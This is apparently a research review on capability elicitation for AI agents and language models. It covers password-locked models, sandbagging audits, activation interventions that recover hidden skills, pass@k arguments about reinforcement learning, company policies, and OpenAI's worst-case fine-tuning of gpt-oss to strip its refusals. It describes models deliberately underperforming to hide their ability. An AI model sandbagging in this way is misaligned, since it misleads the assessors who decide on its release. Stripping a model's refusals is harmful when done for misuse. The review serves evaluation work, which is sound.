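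EDL depends on the training method, so a badly chosen learning rate can make an existing skill look as if training had taught it. Donoway and colleagues cover only training on example answers, not on rewards, but it is still possible to set a rough upper limit on the information rewards could supply. The XLand agent's reward at each step was 0 or 1, so 100 million steps could supply up to 100 million bits, enough to have taught it almost anything the task required.

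### Fixed weights, many samples and other tasks

If a model's weights stay fixed, fine-tuning can't have taught it the skill, but the prompt may have. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) gives the example of translating French words. Asking the model to act as a professional translator draws only on what it already knows, whereas putting a French–English dictionary in the prompt gives it the answers. AdA falls between these cases because it gathers the facts of each task during the test.

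Sampling the original model many times can show that it could already succeed before fine-tuning, as it could on Car-Ramp. The assessor also needs to know how often guessing would succeed, and a success reached by luck may not carry over to a slightly different task.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, use such budgets to distinguish elicitation from creation. They define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can practically produce within given limits. Training that makes some of these behaviours more frequent is elicitation, and training that adds new ones to the set is creation. The same gain can therefore count as creation with a budget of 100 samples and as elicitation with a budget of 100,000.

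Gains on tasks the model wasn't fine-tuned on are good evidence of an existing skill when the training was brief and could hardly have taught what those tasks need. For instance, a few worked maths problems can't teach a model to program. But longer training may teach something useful for both the trained task and the others. A lack of transfer is only weak evidence that the skill was missing, because fine-tuning can bring out a skill in one setting and leave it unused in another.

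### Language models with a locked skill

Greenblatt and colleagues take a language model that is good at a task and train it further, to give good answers when the prompt contains a certain password and to imitate a much weaker model when it doesn't. They can confirm that the skill is still there by supplying the password. By leaving the password out, they can see how much of the skill fine-tuning recovers, and so how often it misses a skill that is present. That miss rate is $m$ in the hide-and-seek section's calculation.

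The main tasks were writing programs, solving competition maths problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. On the tasks with long answers, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. One likely reason is that a choice among four options supplies at most 2 bits of information on average, while a whole program supplies far more.

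After training on enough good demonstrations, the models performed nearly as well without the password as with it on every task except explaining mistakes. The hidden skill for that task had come from reinforcement learning, and the reference explanations were probably hard for the model to imitate. Training on the strong model's own explanations recovered almost all of the skill.

Training on one subject usually restored performance on the others. Demonstrations from one area of maths restored performance in the other areas, and a model with both coding and maths locked improved on both after training on just one. This happened even when each subject had its own password, though the carry-over between MMLU subjects varied. The demonstrations can't have taught all those subjects, so they must mostly have undone a general habit of answering badly.

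On two of the four tasks, training on a few of the weak model's own answers slightly raised the score. Those answers were mostly wrong, so they can't have taught the model to do better. Apparently, just disturbing a model's weights can partly restore a hidden skill.

Poor demonstrations limited how much skill fine-tuning recovered. Models trained on answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, did better than Llama 7B but generally worse than they did with the password, no matter how many answers were used. An assessor who can't do the task well, and has no model that can, may therefore underestimate a model's skill even after fine-tuning it.

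The team also tried training without good demonstrations. In one method, the locked model wrote 640 answers per round for 50 rounds. A checker marked each answer right or wrong, and the model trained on the best 64 from each round. This recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and on explaining mistakes, provided that the weak model the locked one imitated was sometimes right. Results were worse on maths, where the weak model was very bad. When the locked model produced random text, training on scores recovered nothing, because there were no successes to reinforce. Starting with a few mediocre demonstrations often helped.

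### Later experiments with hidden skills

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, one group prepared five models, two of which sandbagged (hid their true ability) when tested on some tasks, and another group had to find them. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in every sandbagging model.

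One demonstration sometimes also improved the models that weren't hiding anything. A large gain from one demonstration is therefore good evidence that a model had more skill than it showed, but not that anyone had hidden that skill. The model may just have misinterpreted the task. Even when the auditors could train the models, they classified only two of the five correctly.

Taylor and colleagues found that training on other tasks did not restore the hidden skills, which seems to contradict the earlier results. But they used demonstrations from tasks the models were already doing as well as they could. Greenblatt and colleagues used demonstrations from subjects that were also locked, so their training directly opposed the habit of answering badly.

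Recent methods recover hidden skills without any fine-tuning. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, compare a model's internal activity when it answers honestly and when it underperforms. The difference gives a direction $v$ in the list of numbers $h$ that passes between the network's layers. While the model answers, they replace the component of $h$ in that direction with its honest value $t^*$:

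$$h \;\mapsto\; h - (h^\top v)\,v + t^* v.$$

They do this at a few layers and use the same values for every question, so the change carries no information about any particular answer. In eleven password-locked models, the change recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning did. A random direction recovered almost none of it. The knowledge must therefore have come from the network itself, which makes this one of the clearest demonstrations of a latent skill.

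The method needs examples of honest behaviour for comparison. In the main experiments, these came from supplying the password, but an assessor testing an unfamiliar model might not have any. Recovery also varied across models that another team had locked, from 99% and 94% for two versions of Mistral to only 44% for Gemma. The method also failed to restore coherent answers in models altered by a technique called circuit breaking, so a failure with this method doesn't show that a skill is missing.

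Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, switched off small parts of four models told to answer MMLU questions wrongly. They chose the parts whose links to related parts weakened most when the model underperformed. This always recovered more accuracy than switching off the same number of random parts did on average, though the amount varied by model. Accuracy under honest instructions fell by at most 1.25 percentage points.

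### Why a natural skill may be harder to recover

A password lock is a simple condition added to a skill that already works. Le and colleagues found that the lock behaves much like a switch. In one model, accuracy stayed low as they moved the internal value towards its honest level, then rose steeply about 61% of the way there. An agent may have no such switch if it fails because its skills are entangled, or because nothing in its training linked the goal to the right behaviour.

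The hidden skill may also have been easier to recover than one a model had merely come across in its original training, because in most of their experiments Greenblatt and colleagues gave their models extra training on the task before or during the locking. The weak model had also learned by imitating the strong one, which made occasional successes more likely and so gave training on scores some good answers to reinforce.

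The timing of the lock also matters. In a toy task, very small networks locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as those locked afterwards, though still few. Le and colleagues recovered nearly all of the hidden performance in models that had learned to underperform through reinforcement learning rather than with a password. But those models still responded to a clear cue, a statement that they were being evaluated.

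Recovering a locked skill from one demonstration is therefore closer to a best case than a typical one. An agent that doesn't improve after one demonstration, or after a hundred, may still have the skill in a less accessible form.

### Pass@k and what reinforcement learning adds

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or only makes its existing successes more frequent. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If the model has made $n$ attempts and $c$ were correct, the standard estimate is

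$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k},$$

the chance that a random selection of $k$ of those attempts includes a correct one. With 2 correct answers in 64 attempts, pass@1 is 3% and pass@8 is 24%.

Training can raise pass@1 but lower pass@k for large $k$. For example, a model might solve each problem in a set on 10% of attempts before training, then solve half of them on 60% of attempts and the rest never. Its pass@1 would rise from 10% to 30%, but its pass@64 would fall from almost 100% to 50%. According to *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026), an influential 2025 paper by Yue and others found that the trained model's advantage on maths disappeared at large $k$, and concluded that training had only redistributed probability among answers the original model could already give.

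Li and Liu explain why this can happen. Many training methods reward good answers but include a penalty for departing from the original behaviour, as VPT's did. If $p_0(y)$ is the original probability of answer $y$, $R(y)$ its reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the best possible result is

$$q(y) \propto p_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

Fine-tuning can make a rare answer common, but an answer with zero probability stays at zero. Suppose correct answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. A model that was right once in 1,000 attempts would be right 96% of the time after fine-tuning. A user who had tried it only a few times before fine-tuning would think it had learned something new. Language models give almost every possible answer some tiny probability, so in practice the outcome depends on whether a correct answer is likely enough to turn up during training.

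### Tool-using agents

Zhai and colleagues asked whether the same holds for agents that search for information over several steps. They used reinforcement learning to train a model with 7 billion weights on 200 questions, then gave the trained and original models 64 attempts each at every one of 300 test problems. Some were comparison questions, which need two independent searches. Others were bridge questions, where the first search determines what to look for in the next, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. The test also included maths problems, which allowed no searching and were not part of the training.

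| Problems (100 of each) | Solved by original | Solved after training | Newly solved | No longer solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On bridge questions, the trained model was slightly worse on a single attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) but pulled ahead as the number of attempts grew. A copy trained instead to imitate expert searches for the same 200 questions solved only 73 bridge questions. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can extend an agent's abilities when the task needs several dependent steps.

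The evidence for this is thin. If training had made no difference, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. Combining both kinds of search question gives a split of ten to two, and one at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The result also comes from one small model and one simple search tool.

Nor does failure in 64 attempts mean that the original model could never solve those problems. A wider gap at 64 attempts can even come from making rare successes more frequent, as this invented problem shows:

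| | One attempt | 64 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training (0.5% success rate) | 0.5% | 27% | 99% |
| After training (5% success rate) | 5% | 96% | Almost 100% |

Zhai and colleagues' own analysis points towards this explanation. The trained model mostly used the same kinds of search as the original but favoured those that more often led to a correct answer. Still, when limited to 64 attempts, it solves problems that the original did not solve within that limit.

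### Competition maths outside the training set

*Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (Deng, 2026) reports a test with many more attempts. Deng trained Mathstral-7B, a maths model, on about 8,800 problems and tested it on the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American competition. The model predates both. In one version of the training, each problem came with a smaller model's wrong attempt at a different problem, which Deng hoped would push the model to explore more widely. None of the models received such attempts during testing. The table gives pass@1,024:

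| Model | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, usual prompt | 58.4% | 62.7% |
| Original, prompt used in training | 64.2% | 55.5% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 66.9% | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with unrelated wrong attempts | 72.6% | 71.7% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning gave mixed results. The altered version beat the original model at every number of attempts from 1 to 1,024, which would not happen if training had only concentrated probability on problems the model could already solve easily. Over the two years, it solved 13 problems that the original never solved under its usual prompt, and failed on two that the original had solved.

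The size of the gain depends partly on the prompt. Deng reports gains of 14.2 and 9.0 points over the original with its usual prompt. Against the original's better prompt each year, the gains are 8.4 and 9.0 points, which is fewer than three problems a year because each edition has only 30. On the 2024 edition, which the model may have seen in training, the altered version scored 68.3%, lower than the original's 72.3%.

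AIME is also a poor test with this many attempts, because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. For any given problem, 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right answer. Models don't guess evenly, but some correct answers may still be luck. Deng checked the reasoning on the 2024 problems and reports a rigorous solution to one of the three that only the altered version solved, but no valid solution to any of the four that only the original solved.

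Neither experiment rules out that the original model had a very small chance of solving the "new" problems. Both used 7-billion-weight models and modest amounts of training, so they provide little evidence about the much longer reinforcement learning that leading developers now use.

### The tests applied to the earlier agents

Few of the teams in the earlier sections ran more than one or two of these tests. A dash in the table means the test doesn't apply or the team reported no clear result.

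| Agent and task | Help given | Fresh network | Success beforehand | Tasks not trained on | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLand, Make Follow Easy | 111,000 episodes of fine-tuning | Far behind on average over all tasks | None seen | – | Can't tell |
| XLand, new goal mid-episode | New goal, weights fixed | – | Familiar kinds of goal | – | Already had the skills |
| CoinRun, moved coin | 100,000 steps of fine-tuning | – | 59%, mostly by accident | – | Probably had most of the skill |
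| AdA, new tasks | Up to 12 practice trials, weights fixed | – | Did well on 40% of tasks | All test tasks were new | Could already explore, then learned the facts of each task |
| VPT, diamond pickaxe | 1.4 million episodes of fine-tuning | A few sticks | None seen | – | Had some of the skills, the rest unclear |
| STEVE-1, planks | Two requests instead of one, weights fixed | – | Almost none | – | Could already do both steps |
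| SIMA 2, virtual landscapes | Practice in city scenes | – | – | Better on most tasks in natural scenes | Improved a general skill, origin unclear |
| Kinetix, hard walker | Fine-tuning on the level | Failed | None seen | – | Had parts of the skill and learned the rest |
| Kinetix, Car-Ramp | A little fine-tuning | Failed | About 5% | – | Could already make the jump, but unreliably |
| Hide-and-seek, Shelter Construction | Fine-tuning with a new output layer | Same final score, slightly faster | – | – | Can't tell |
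| Humanoid behavioural foundation model | 20 episodes of search, policy weights fixed | – | – | – | Already had better policies |

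## Making elicitation part of a capability assessment

When an assessor reports that an agent can't do something, someone may rely on that report to release the agent's weights or let it work unsupervised. The experiments so far suggest an argument for trying elicitation first:

1. A zero-shot score shows only what an agent can at least do.
2. Cheap procedures sometimes raise that score greatly.
3. People who later use or adapt the agent can apply the same procedures.
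4. So nobody should report that a skill is absent without having tried to elicit it.

### Why a low first score settles so little

A zero-shot score can be too high as well as too low. Blind play can succeed quite often, as it did in CoinRun, and the test task may have leaked into the agent's training. The score is a reliable minimum only if it clearly beats guessing, covers enough episodes to rule out luck and comes from tasks that are new to the agent.

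Low-effort elicitation procedures sometimes reveal skills that zero-shot tests miss, which is enough reason to include them in a capability assessment. AdA did well on far more tasks when it had several attempts, and STEVE-1 usually made planks when given the request in two steps. For language models, the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

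Some agents, such as the hide-and-seek agents, gain little from elicitation. An agent's first score is also a poor guide to whether it will improve, as results from the three sizes of VPT showed.

Some claims that an agent lacks a skill need no elicitation because they follow from the design of the agent or the task. For example, an agent with no goal input can't take instructions, and no player can win more than 61% of first attempts at the Mastermind game described earlier.

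### What users can change

Whether other people can repeat a procedure depends on their access to the agent:

| Access | What the person can change | Elicitation that matches it |
|---|---|---|
| A service with fixed weights | Goals, number of attempts, sometimes tools | Rewording, demonstrations, repeated attempts |
| A service that offers fine-tuning | Also the weights, within the service's limits | Fine-tuning through the same service |
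| A copy of the weights | Everything | Fine-tuning with all the data and compute the person could afford |

A report on what people can do with a service whose weights they can't change need not cover skills that appear only after fine-tuning. But the developer may later enable fine-tuning or release the weights, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, lists both as examples of changes that can call for a new assessment. Someone may also steal the weights. And if fine-tuning on a few examples works far better than any prompt the assessor tried, a user may still find a better prompt.

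Fine-tuning may create a skill rather than reveal it. That matters if the question is what the network already contains, and the reveal-or-teach tests can help to answer it. It matters less for a decision about releasing weights, because someone who can teach an agent a dangerous skill in an afternoon is as much of a concern as someone who finds the skill already there. The release decision depends instead on how much the training costs and how much it relies on this particular agent, since withholding the agent prevents little if a fresh network gets just as far for the same money.

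### What an agent can do and what it will do

An elicited score estimates what an agent can do when someone tries hard to get its best performance. Someone who plans to use the agent as is needs the score it gets without elicitation. For example, a warehouse buying a robot should care more about how it performs in normal use than about how it might perform after a million more training steps.

Elicitation can make a very large difference to a language model's score, because these models often refuse requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) tested gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight language model. The released version scored zero on long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After training that removed the refusals and improved its performance in biology, it beat human experts, who scored about 20%.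 The zero accurately describes the released model's behavior but is no evidence of how much it knows.

### How much a failure can prove

No finite effort can prove that a skill is absent. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have brought out latent abilities in models, sometimes long after release. An assessor can still make a limited claim that names the methods, the budget and the highest success rate consistent with the results. For example, 200 failures in a row rule out success rates above about 1.5% under those conditions, at the 95% confidence level. This limit doesn't apply to untried methods.

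An assessment can allow for better methods by adding a safety margin. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published an example protocol for testing whether models can act autonomously (METR, 2024), as well as research meant to inform the size of such a margin. The size is hard to choose with confidence. Anthropic, an AI company, dropped a fixed sixfold margin in 2024 because its techniques couldn't predict reliably enough how models would improve, according to the public history of its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026).

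Assessors can also overcorrect. METR warns that they may overestimate the model's capabilities if they discount failures that they wrongly blame on the test set-up.

An assessor doesn't need to try elicitation on every task, which would be impossible when XLand's grammar alone allows more than $10^{37}$ games. Elicitation is needed only to support a claim that a skill is absent, and a random sample can support a general claim. Suppose an agent fails many tasks, and elicitation helps with none of 60 chosen at random. The assessor can then be 95% confident that the same procedure would help with fewer than 5% of the failed tasks. A sample this small could easily miss a rare but dangerous task, so the assessor should pick those by hand.

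### A protocol for a generalist agent

These steps combine the lessons of the earlier experiments with published guidance:

1. Before testing, write down the claim, whom it concerns, what those people could spend and what counts as success. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, propose a protocol for registering evaluations in advance, which makes it harder to move the pass mark later. The AI Security Institute also recommends a suitable baseline and a pilot study.
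2. Choose every task that could change the decision, plus a random sample of the rest. Check that each task is possible, for example by having a person complete it.
3. Run the zero-shot test over many episodes and watch some of them. An agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal needs different help from one that gets stuck.
4. Restate the goal in several ways, split it into steps and, if the agent can use one, give a demonstration. Pick the best version on practice episodes and retest it on fresh ones.
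5. Allow repeated attempts, both with and without memory of earlier ones. Report the success rate on the last attempt separately from the chance of at least one success.
6. Fine-tune at several budgets, each about ten times the last, and repeat each run with different random seeds. Try at least one method that protects old skills from forgetting. Test on variants of the task that weren't in the fine-tuning.
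7. Train a fresh network at each budget. If possible, also fine-tune an early copy of the agent that can already see and move but has practised few tasks.
8. Try the same methods on a skill the agent is known to have, after hiding it, to estimate how often they miss a skill that is present.
9. Report the score at every budget, including the procedures that didn't help.

An assessor can run the less demanding steps on every chosen task and fine-tune only where the result would affect a decision. If the agent succeeds reliably once the goal is reworded, fine-tuning is not needed to refute a claim that it lacks the skill.

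### An invented example

Suppose a company wants to release the weights of an agent that controls warehouse robots. It asks an assessor whether the agent can open a latched safety gate or switch off another robot's power. The assessor assumes that a determined user might spend $10,000 and tests both tasks in a simulator. Each figure below is the success rate over 200 fresh episodes. For fine-tuning and training from scratch, the assessor retests the best of three runs.

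| Procedure | Cost | Gate, agent | Gate, fresh network | Power, agent | Power, fresh network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | – | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Best of 20 wordings | $10 | 2% | – | 0% | – |
| Tenth attempt, memory kept | $20 | 3% | – | 0% | – |
| 1 million training steps | $100 | 31% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 million training steps | $1,000 | 78% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 million training steps | $10,000 | 86% | 70% | 0% | 0% |

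After the first test, the company might have reported that the agent could do neither task. That would have been badly wrong about the gate, because anyone with the weights, a suitable simulator and $1,000 can produce an agent that opens it 78% of the time. A fresh network trained for the same money reaches only 2%, so releasing the weights would make it much cheaper to produce an agent that can open the gate. The release makes less difference to someone with $10,000, since that is enough to train a fresh network to 70%.

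If the company keeps the weights and only sells access to the agent, the relevant success rate is 3%, though the sample is small enough that the true rate could be about 6%. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often users can try, because at a 3% rate, 100 independent series of attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. These results don't show whether the agent already knew how to open the gate before fine-tuning.

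The assessor also hid a known skill, opening ordinary doors, in ten copies of the agent. Fine-tuning recovered it in eight of them, so the method missed it 20% of the time. Suppose the assessor initially thought it equally likely that the agent had the power-switching skill or lacked it, and that fine-tuning would certainly fail if it was absent. Using the formula from the hide-and-seek section, the probability that the agent has the skill falls to

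$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 17\%.$$

A natural skill may be harder to recover than a deliberately hidden one. If the true miss rate were 50%, the probability would be 33%.

The assessor can therefore report that no procedure tried, at up to $10,000, made the agent switch off another robot in 200 test episodes, and that the agent probably lacks the skill. These results don't establish that nobody could train it to do so. The fresh network also scored zero throughout, which suggests that neither network received a reward to learn from. Fine-tuning on a few demonstrations would be a sensible next test.

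### What official rules and company policies require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a chapter on safety and security. Its lead drafters call the code a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. According to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission is to begin enforcing them a year later.

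The code requires much of what follows from this argument. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the relevant appendix, under which companies that sign must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, reduce the risk of underestimating a model or being deceived by it, and match the abilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use. The examples include fine-tuning, better prompts, more computing time for each answer, and scaffolding, which is software that helps a model plan and use tools.

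The chapter's text, in a copy titled *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lets companies use a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out systemic risk. This is sensible because it spares them elaborate tests when a simple one is enough. But if "conclusively" is taken literally, a failed test can hardly ever meet that standard. The chapter also covers only general-purpose models with systemic risk, so it probably wouldn't apply to agents like those in XLand or Kinetix.

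In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits to estimating everything an expected attacker could get out of a model. It tests a version that almost never refuses, using the strongest settings and the best scaffolding. It says testers should also consider fine-tuning if OpenAI plans to release the weights. It treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the document gives no details of the evaluations, so an outsider can't tell from it how much effort is enough.

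OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets European and Californian rules, adds that it has sometimes treated a model as dangerous because it couldn't rule the danger out. A recent case shows why this can be reasonable. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a then-unreleased model, had reached "Critical", the highest risk level for cybersecurity. Less than four weeks later, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model did meet that threshold when given the right tools and access. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the *Preparedness Framework*, so these commitments may change.

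Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has become less specific about elicitation. The 2025 version required tests on models without safety training, on the assumption that attackers might bypass the safeguards or steal the weights. Researchers had to consider the fine-tuning, scaffolding and expert prompting a realistic attacker could use, and do at least some basic fine-tuning. Version 3.4 (2026) has no such requirement. In it, Anthropic promises significant effort to investigate the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations, and regular reports that include the results. Anthropic says it can't yet specify far in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and it deals with legal requirements in separate documents. The change in wording therefore doesn't show that its researchers now do less elicitation.

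A written requirement doesn't guarantee good practice either. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had left basic techniques out of some of its evaluations, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models as a result, and it began tracking such omissions.

The AI Security Institute gives more practical advice in its checklist, where it tells researchers to fix obvious failures, work through the prompting techniques that could help, keep test material out of training and share negative results. Its example techniques all leave the model's weights unchanged, so someone assessing an open-weight model would need to add fine-tuning.

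### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous other people could make it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that a rigorous assessment should cover the ways an attacker could feasibly modify the model, including fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues ran the tests on the larger model, gpt-oss-120b.

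Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, specialised data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. That assumption makes a from-scratch control less useful. Their main comparisons were with existing models, including other open-weight models and OpenAI's o3. OpenAI had judged o3 below "High", the risk level at which a model could, for example, give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

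OpenAI researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss for answering unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving the model's general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and answer specialist questions. Some of the training material asked gpt-oss to find errors that o3 had inserted into laboratory instructions.

The biology scores rose substantially. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding web browsing, so fine-tuning may have taught the model fairly little biology. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of the team's four tests and did worse on the other three. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On outside tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1, another open-weight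 model, with browsing.

For cybersecurity, the team trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which players break into software to find a hidden piece of text. On professional-level challenges kept out of training, its score rose by less than the margin of error. In five simulated computer networks, every model failed completely without hints.

The same methods had less room to improve performance in cybersecurity, because the original model never refused in these tests and browsing rarely helped. Even after training with the browser, gpt-oss didn't try it in 74% of attempts. Many failures came from poor use of time, trouble with tools or giving up on a promising approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues suggest that earlier training had already developed most of these general skills, leaving little for cybersecurity training to add.

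They tried other methods too. Training on another model's successful solutions and letting gpt-oss choose among several possible next steps each added at most four percentage points. To estimate the effect of many more attempts, they fitted the formula

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^{k^\alpha},$$

where $p$ is the success rate of a single attempt and $\alpha$ allows for attempts that tend to fail for the same reason. If $\alpha$ is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is 0.5, 100 attempts are worth only 10 independent ones. By this estimate, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to afford that many, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

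OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area even after fine-tuning, and the results contributed to the decision to release it. Wallace and colleagues also found that on most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as the original gpt-oss. They hadn't fine-tuned the other models, so the comparison probably understates what attackers could already do with them. This somewhat strengthens the conclusion that gpt-oss adds only a little risk.

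The study is weaker evidence of an upper limit on what gpt-oss can do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and their scaffolding simple. They also didn't restore the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data. Restoring them might not help much, because o4-mini, a similar model trained without the same reduction in biology data, scored about the same on biology.

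They don't report testing their methods on a hidden skill that the model was known to have. The small gain in cybersecurity could therefore mean either that the model had little hidden ability or that the methods failed to bring it out. The overall conclusion also assumes that OpenAI was right to rate o3 below High. If OpenAI underestimated o3, a score below o3's would be less reassuring.
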